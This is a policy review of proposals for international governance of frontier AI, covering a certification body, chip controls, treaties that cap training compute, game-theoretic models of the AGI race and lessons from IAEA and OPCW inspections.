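A standards organisation puts more pressure on governments because it can check whether they keep their promises. These checks can range from countries reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a check between these two in strictness. Its International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine a country's laws and regulators, and those regulators would oversee the companies.

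National authorities would license developers and data centres according to agreed minimum standards. The IAIO would certify a country if it had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet them. If a country doesn't, the FAA can stop its airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that international agreements with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but the reason may be that states are more willing to sign and keep agreements in areas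 where they expect to make money.

Certifying countries also protects commercial secrets, since foreign inspectors don't need to enter a company's laboratory. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear secrets. A country with few experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which would make membership cheaper.

Punishing a country that breaks an agreement also harms the country imposing the punishment, so each government hopes that another will do it. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring every member to write the trade bans into its own law as a condition of certification. The bans would then apply as soon as a country lost its certificate. A government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. However, such an agreement is harder to launch, and if one very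 large market left, others might follow.

The board would include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier AI. Trager and colleagues leave the voting rule to negotiation but set out three ways to keep powerful countries interested: votes weighted by something like GDP, permanent seats, or decisions by consensus. They would like governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit, starting with a small group if necessary. The IAIO would not strictly need a treaty, because countries would enforce its certificates through their own trade laws.

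Import bans would be harder to enforce on AI than on aircraft parts, because customs officers can stop a part at the border but a model's answers arrive over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that export-control methods would have to evolve to deal with software. The sanction also works best against countries that depend on the other members' markets more than those members depend on them. If the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to break the rules or give up many of the best models. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

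The proposals divide politically over using chip exports as leverage. The World Internet Conference framework describes export controls and technological blockades as a cause of the mistrust that prevents cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led that framework, also co-wrote Trager and colleagues' plan, in which export controls help sustain the system. The two positions are compatible if the same rules apply to everyone, but a country already under export controls may need to be persuaded of that.

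### Rationing chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024; online July 2025) relies even more heavily on chips. It describes four institutions that would support one another: national regulation, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement and a joint development project led by the United States.

National regulation would come first. When Belfield was writing, companies already had to report the largest training runs to some governments. Later, they might have to submit a risk assessment before training, protect their models against theft by foreign states, and get permission before release. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes. It would promote research and shared benefits, and monitor whether national rules met common standards. It could eventually try inspecting data centres.

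The chips agreement would penalize countries without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing the most advanced chips. Governments would first give each chip a unique identifier and record it in a registry, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits.

This could work because AI chips depend on so few suppliers. According to Belfield, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The threat is weaker against a country that can make advanced chips itself. The plan also assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would undermine it. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if the shorter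 forecasts for AGI are right.

### Treaties that limit training

Stronger proposals would limit AI development directly, usually by capping the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues found that suggested thresholds for regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Even the highest would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, by Belfield's figure.

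The rules for models above the threshold matter more than its exact value. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would allow larger models if they passed an audit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would let a single international organisation build them.

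| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Safety institutes would set it | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁴ calculations |
| Above the threshold | Training allowed if the risk is acceptable | Training banned for everyone | Training allowed only inside MAGIC |
| Who decides | National safety institutes | The United States and China, each with a veto | No voting rule given |
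| Who pays | Not specified | Members of the governing council | Member states |

Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would examine a large model at intervals during its training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

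The word "unacceptable" is hard to apply because, according to Britain's institute, tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute that demanded proof of safety would block almost every model, but accepting weaker evidence might let a dangerous one through. Each institute would probably also do the most sensitive tests on its own country's models, so the American government would have to trust a Chinese institute's judgement of a Chinese company, and vice versa.

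Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a simpler and much harsher rule. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and pay for it. It would decide by consensus, appoint a director-general for a four-year term, and oversee a technical body. In urgent cases, the director-general could tighten the rules immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries could join the agreement, and perhaps later the council. Scher and colleagues justify the council's small size by citing the two countries'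 leading position and the need to change rules quickly.

A developer would need approval for any training run above 10²² calculations and could not exceed 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 such chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so a secret project would have to run that long or use many more chips. But the 16 chips would pass the lower limit in about a week, so smaller violations would be much harder to detect.

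The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the computing power needed to train it. Scher and colleagues regret the ban but think it unavoidable. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the cap would no longer prevent its training. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies had roughly 5,000 technical staff, so this is feasible. But it would put a whole scientific field under surveillance.

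Critics worry that such a system would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and controllable, but someone who doubts either point will mainly see the drawbacks of the surveillance.

Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. A formal finding that either country had broken the treaty would apparently also need that country's agreement. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on the two countries' intelligence services. The technical body would share everything it knew with both governments, neither country could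 interfere with the other's satellites, and whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

Penalties begin with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that had never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear powers, keeping that promise after a strike on its own territory. Between these two countries, the agreement would depend on each side's fear of what the other might do, and on a shared belief that superintelligence would be worse for both.

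Scher and colleagues say their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they still saw no political will for it when it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They also describe a staged route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, as earlier arms control did.

### A single developer

MAGIC would ban work on advanced AI worldwide except in one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Member states would order cloud providers to block training runs above the limit and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not join.

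The consortium would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. It would build more capable systems only if it succeeded, and would stop if it failed. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison. Members would share the benefits, starting with the results of specialised scientific systems, for example in medicine.

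A monopoly removes the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, but Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes the variety of approaches that may be needed to solve a hard scientific problem. They also recognise a conflict between openness and security, and would let many countries join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. They deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree. More importantly, they do not settle which governments could give MAGIC orders, although it would possess the most powerful technology in the world if it succeeded.

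Belfield's joint project is less ambitious at first and therefore easier to imagine. The United States, its allies and private companies would start with a pilot, expand it if it went well, and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. One reason for pooling resources is cost, since Belfield thinks the largest training runs of 2030 could require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

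Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has examined Intelsat as a precedent for a joint AGI project. The United States and its partners founded this satellite consortium in 1964. Members' votes reflected their investment, so the United States had the largest say but not sole control. Such an arrangement gives the leading country a reason to join, which MAGIC does not. However, China would probably start outside the project, so its race with the United States would continue and might intensify. Scholefield and colleagues would exempt no international laboratory from the rules. This seems the safer principle, because shared ownership by several governments does not make a model less dangerous.

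### Whether to begin with a working group

Nearly all the stronger bodies depend on groundwork that a working group could start now. The IAIO needs agreed minimum standards before it can certify anyone. The conditional treaty needs tests that different countries trust. Belfield's agency would grow out of cooperation between safety institutes, and even Scher and colleagues' route to a ban begins with transparency. A group of officials could begin within months, without ratification, and countries could join without giving up any authority. The group could correct a mistake about methods or thresholds at its next meeting, whereas a treaty might lock the mistake in for years.

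Shared understanding also affects what governments will later accept, because a government will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent a danger it does not believe in. Pouget and Dennis call such understanding a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity.

One argument against working groups is that they don't change anyone's incentives. If a group's members learned that a company was about to train a dangerous model, they could warn the company's government, but that government might have its own reasons to let the training continue. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because emissions kept rising for decades after scientists and governments agreed on the basic facts.

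Delay also makes stronger measures harder. Scher and colleagues point out that chips spread to more owners every year, that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and that governments may start building secret facilities. A plan to start small and add powers later works only if those powers are still effective when governments agree to them. Worse, a working group can give governments an excuse to put off harder decisions, since they can say experts are already studying the matter.

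The case for starting with a working group is still stronger, mainly because no government has to wait for a rival to agree to a treaty. But the objection about delay would be fair if the group spent its first two years on shared principles, so it would do better to draft inspection procedures, agree how governments should warn one another of an incident, and define in advance which findings would reopen the question of an agency. It should also start early on a common registry of advanced chips, because recording a chip when it leaves the factory is far easier than finding it several years later.

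## Why governments may not build them: the theory of cooperation

Governments could all agree that an international body would make them safer and still not build it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain why and helps show which of the proposed bodies could overcome the problem.

### What stands in the way

Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle. A government that cares about its position relative to others may prefer leading in a dangerous world to trailing its rival in a safer one. Fear of cheating is a different problem, because it can keep two governments from holding back even when both would prefer to.

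Free riding arises because a safety agency protects countries whether or not they pay for it. Imagine five countries that each gain 3 points from an agency and each pay 2 points towards it. If the benefits shrink by a fifth whenever one country stops paying, that country loses 0.6 points of protection and saves 2. The other four can make the same calculation, and if all five stop paying, there is no agency.

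Short political horizons make this worse. A leader who slows down AI companies faces the downsides immediately, while the benefits may go to a successor, and voters rarely reward anyone for a disaster that did not happen. Finally, governments that disagree about what AGI is will struggle to promise not to build it, or to tell when someone has broken that promise.

### RAND's model of the race

The best-known puzzle about cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, each ends up worse off than if both had cooperated. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when competition over AGI has this structure.

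In the basic model, two identical countries simultaneously make a single choice between a baseline pace and a faster pace achieved by neglecting safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A and the loser a smaller amount B, for instance from using the winner's technology. At equal speeds each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both face expected harm c from misuse, war or loss of control.

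A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2 points. When c is 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, neither wants to accelerate first. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Once one country accelerates, both are in danger whether or not the other follows, so the other only lowers its own chance of winning by holding back.

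That last result depends on the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. If a second racer added enough danger, a government might hold back even if its rival was racing. The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. It does not assign real-world values to A, B, c or x, so we cannot use it to determine which game the United States and China are playing.

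A second version of the model has many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Each country can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. This threat can sustain restraint if, until AGI arrives, countries do better when both are cautious than when both race, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because there may be no later rounds to carry it out in.

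### How large the prize and the danger are

The five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about almost every number in such a model. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned them without imposing a definition of AGI.

James Fearon thinks AGI would bring a smaller military advantage than many people assume. It is unlikely to provide a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed state without AGI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, being second to build AGI is much less frightening. Miles Brundage, who is more worried about the danger, expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He also points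 out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do.

Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can roughly follow one another's progress. On these assumptions, the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty in which states misjudge their rivals, and a faster but more open race could be safer. Openness is the weak point of this argument because, as Kreps concedes, a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not, which is another prisoner's dilemma.

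Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who think AGI could emerge by the early to mid-2030s, doubt that inspection can work. Civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors would need access deep enough to expose a country's secrets. They therefore reject an "IAEA for AI" and propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies, whose rules would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. They say this would work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long or gain much from one, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. Under those conditions the reward for cheating would be modest, so most other agreements would have a fair chance too.

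### A game between two states

A simpler game with invented numbers shows what inspection can and cannot do. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same choices.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

A state gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had raced.

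If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability p, and a penalty then reduces its payoff by F, racing alone is worth 4 − pF on average. Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − pF, or pF ≥ 1. Inspectors therefore have to catch at least half of lone racers if the penalty is 2, and at least a quarter if it is 4.

However, mutual racing is still stable. If its rival races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining, and a penalty on lone racers does not change that choice. A penalty on all racers could change it, but it is hard to see who would impose one if both leading powers are racing.

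So each state still has to judge what the other will do. If it thinks its rival will show restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth q(4 − pF) + (1 − q). Restraint is at least as good when q × pF is at least 1. At the minimum, where pF equals 1, a state would show restraint only if it were certain that its rival would too. If the penalty is 2 and inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, pF is 1.6 and a state needs to be only 62.5 per cent confident. Better inspection reduces the trust an agreement needs, but some trust is always necessary.

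### Where the penalty comes from

One proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat is not credible. Sabotage could also be part of the race itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that in a single-round game the United States and China would each sabotage the other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

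A more believable penalty is that the rival starts racing again. In the game above, a cheat caught in time would then get 1 instead of 4, a penalty of 3, so inspectors would need to catch only a third of cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a more detailed model on this idea and gets a similar figure, 32 per cent. Catching that share may be enough to make cheating a bad bet, but about two in three cheats would still succeed, and few defence ministries would feel safe with that.

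The rival must also discover a secret project in time. In Gan's model, both countries pause AI development but computing power keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. The lagging country would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started when the pause began, but under 6 months if it started two years later. Inspectors must therefore work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

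Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But if the reasoning is right, an inspectorate with a fixed budget and fixed methods would become less useful every year. Gan also counts only the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out the risk of revealing secrets, which is what worries Vaynman and Volpe.

### What institutions can change

Most of the proposed institutions would change at least one number in the two-state game.

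| Job | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Raises p | Fewer cheats escape |
| Imposing trade bans or other penalties | Raises F | Inspectors can miss more cheats |
| Sharing the benefits of AI among members | Raises the 3 | At 3.5, pF needs to be only 0.5 |
| Limiting how far a cheat can get ahead | Lowers the 4 | At 3.5, pF needs to be only 0.5 |
| Protecting states that restrain | Raises the 0 | At 1, racing is no longer the better reply to a racer |
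| Establishing how dangerous a race is | Lowers governments' estimates of the 4, 1 and 0 | If all fall by 1, racing alone no longer beats restraint |
| Holding regular meetings between officials | Raises q | Restraint becomes less of a gamble |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) separates verification, which gives states confidence that others are complying, from enforcement, which raises the penalty for cheating. An agreement may need both because, in the game, pF is zero whenever the penalty F is zero, however good the inspectors are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) focuses instead on the 4, the payoff for defecting alone, and favours the agreement under which defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning.

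Whether governments should begin with a working group depends partly on which game they are playing. In a true prisoner's dilemma, regular meetings achieve little by themselves, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back can get its highest payoff (4 in the table) by racing. In a coordination game, the same assurance may be enough for both to hold back. A working group is therefore most useful if governments already think a race is very dangerous, or if the group can convince them of this.

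*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that many decision-makers already take the danger seriously enough not to want to race if others hold back. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, racing while others hold back is not worthwhile once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They add that the usual reason for racing, the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason to expect the race to end in war or loss of control.

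This is persuasive for anyone who accepts such a risk estimate. A government that puts the risk at 1 or 2 per cent may not want an agreement. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 each if they avoid disaster. Mutual caution gives the higher expected score only if recklessness carries a risk of disaster above about 13 per cent.

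### More countries, and companies

The two-state game leaves out other states. When inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats and the penalty is 2, a state needs to be 62.5 per cent confident that the others will restrain themselves before it does the same. A single rival that is 85 per cent likely to restrain itself is above that threshold. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them restrain themselves is only 52 per cent, so if one racer is enough to spoil the agreement, the state should race.

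This favours starting with the few countries that could build frontier AI. For this reason, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model only two players, but allow one to be ahead. They find that a leader that fears catastrophe may pause, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. An agreement might then have to offer more to the country behind than to the leader. Agreement is no easier when the two are nearly level, because either could win with a short sprint. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

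RAND's model also assumes that governments decide how fast their companies work. In practice, a government could promise restraint and then be unable to impose it on its companies, so an international agreement needs national regulators to enforce it.

Companies might also restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that face a growing risk of disaster as their technology outpaces safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they might race or hold back, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer stable. This result is more hopeful than RAND's, partly because a leading firm in the model can reduce the danger by pausing on its own.

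Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in this model, but politicians who face an election and companies that need their next round of funding have reason to be impatient. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because it lets a firm build a larger lead before its competitor notices. A public body that checks what companies are developing internally could therefore make voluntary restraint more likely, even if it had no power to stop them.

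### Mistaken beliefs

Governments act on the payoffs they expect. Karl Mueller, in a paper for Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might attack a rival's AI projects because it wrongly expects them to produce overwhelming power. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do. But AI companies influence these expectations more than the US government does, and they attract investment by raising them.

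One player's error about risk can also affect how others behave. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that a company that underestimates the danger has less reason to cooperate, and that more cautious companies, knowing this, will trust it less. The same could happen between governments. A shared scientific panel could help correct such errors, which is a good argument for having one, though an accurate assessment could also show that the danger is smaller, or the prize larger, than governments had thought.

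### Whether AGI is too vague or too distant to plan for

Some people who write about AGI doubt that the term is useful. Brundage avoids relying on it because it has so many meanings. Fearon objects that if people can assume a future system will be able to do anything physics allows, no policy can be shown to work against it. He suggests asking what such a system could not do.

These are good reasons not to make "AGI" the trigger for a treaty, since each government could then decide for itself whether the treaty applied. They are weaker reasons not to plan, because rules can use a measurable proxy such as training compute.

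AGI's distance, sometimes raised as an objection to early negotiations, may be a reason to hold them. In the many-round version of RAND's model, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Governments that wait until AGI is obviously close would negotiate when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

Governments can also take "no-regrets" steps, which are useful under any forecast and don't need a rival's consent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled military threats, whatever course AGI takes. Better data-centre security would help against ordinary spies and hackers even if AGI never arrived. In the two-state game, such measures raise a state's payoff above 0 when it shows restraint and its rival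 does not, so they also make an agreement less risky to join. However, they cost money and may slow companies down.

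## The IAEA and weapons inspectorates as models

An agreement between rivals depends on the chance of catching cheats and the penalty for cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency has nearly seventy years of experience with both, which is why so many proposals for an international AI agency start from it. Its inspectors have usually established the facts once they reached the right place, but governments have been much less reliable about acting on those findings.

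### From the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

In June 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them attribute the plan's failure to the start of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. That belief was understandable, since the United States was the only country with the bomb and would have kept it until the controls were working.

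The agency that governments did create, the IAEA, was far weaker. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and its statute took effect in 1957. The statute requires the agency to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Belfield, who wants an AI agency to have the same dual mandate, notes that the first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

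The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended IAEA safeguards. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and accepted "comprehensive" safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers made no such commitment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA checks only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, and only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

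Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared. The IAEA's strongest rules, in the Additional Protocol, came in 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded. The protocol requires states to declare much more and lets inspectors visit places that are not in the declaration. Joining is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force in June 2025, leaving 47 without one.

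### How safeguards work

1. **Declaration.** A state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its facilities work.
2. **Accounting.** Operators record everything that enters and leaves a facility, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container between visits. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.
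4. **Inspection.** Inspectors count and weigh material, and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles. They also study satellite images. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities.
5. **Report.** The director general reports to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 states and decides whether a country has broken its agreement.
6. **Referral.** The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA has almost no power to punish anyone itself.

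Nuclear material accounting works like a warehouse inventory. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, either someone has taken 3 kg or the measurements are slightly off.

Inspectors judge how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The thresholds work well at small sites and less well at large ones. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant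 quantities. Accounting alone cannot rule out theft on that scale, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

Inspectors also have to detect diverted material in time. The IAEA's glossary, quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, says that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn the material into parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested the rest of the weapon. The goal is to detect diversion within about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. However, the IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal into weapon parts takes only seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come too late.

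Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol that suspends most of these checks. In 2005, the Board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about the 15 states that still use it. Exempting small AI developers from inspection would create the same problem, because inspectors would need some way to check that an exempt developer really is small.

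### Iraq, Iran, Syria and Russia

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. At the same time, it was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the complex they were visiting. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much greater powers. The failure to detect it earlier led to the Additional Protocol.

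In the second Iraqi case, by contrast, the IAEA's director general told the Security Council in March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and later searches showed that the inspectors had been right. Even when an inspectorate establishes that a country is complying, it can still fail to reassure a powerful state that has already decided otherwise.

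Iran started a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how, after Iranian whistleblowers exposed the programme, inspectors confirmed the violation, the IAEA's Board referred the case to the UN Security Council, and sanctions brought Iran to negotiate. In the resulting deal, which took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The system worked roughly as its designers intended until the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

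Iran's cooperation then declined. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). By then, inspectors had visited three undeclared sites, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. The IAEA spent years seeking an explanation. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. By November, inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but not to those hit, the IAEA's director general (2025) reported. Iran had yet to give them access to its enriched uranium. The Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran were back in force by then, as the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) noted.

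The strikes on Iran may have delayed its nuclear programme, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the material of greatest concern. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would allow members to bomb an illegal data centre as a last resort. Similarly, it might be unclear after such a strike whether copies of the model had survived elsewhere.

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007. IAEA inspectors reached the site nine months later, after Syria had cleared it, and still found man-made uranium particles. In 2011, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, and its Board referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. The agency was still trying to settle the matter in 2025, when it renewed its inspection efforts, according to Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key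 global tests* (2025).

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal inspection rights than the IAEA. One member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another with 12 hours' notice. No member requested one in the chemical weapons convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another state is politically risky and an unconfirmed accusation is embarrassing. After the OPCW found that Syria had used chemical weapons, its members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the UN Security Council.

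Russia is the hardest case for the OPCW. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but Wasil reports that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation as of November 2024.

A war, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence, rather than routine inspections, first revealed the secret nuclear sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria. Inspectors then produced findings that countries on both sides of a dispute might believe, which an intelligence agency cannot do. This suggests that the first AI agreement should include protection for whistleblowers and a right to visit undeclared sites, rather than leaving them to a protocol 40 years later.

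The IAEA is a weak model for enforcing an AI agreement. Its last step is to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, can veto any penalty. An AI agency that copied this step would therefore have no penalty for the cases it was created to handle. The threat would have to be something else, such as losing access to chips or a rival resuming the race. The agency would also have to inspect the leading powers thoroughly, which the IAEA has never done.

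### Uranium and computing

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" treat chips as the equivalent of uranium, but the other things a developer needs are much harder to control.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can someone copy it? | What gives it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes, by weight | No, making more takes large plants | Radiation and stray particles |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | No, very few factories can make them | Purchase records, but little once a chip is in storage |
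| Data centres | Yes | Only by building another | Power use, cooling and satellite images |
| Model weights | Not reliably | Yes, like any computer file | Large data transfers, if anyone is watching |
| Algorithms | No | Yes, in a conversation | Leaks, publications and the movement of staff |

The supply chain for chips is even more concentrated than that for nuclear goods, which helps with oversight. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors cannot find them with a radiation detector. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, raise this point and add that the release of a model's weights has no real nuclear parallel. The owner of 8 kg of stolen plutonium may notice that it is missing, whereas the owner of a stolen model still has a copy.

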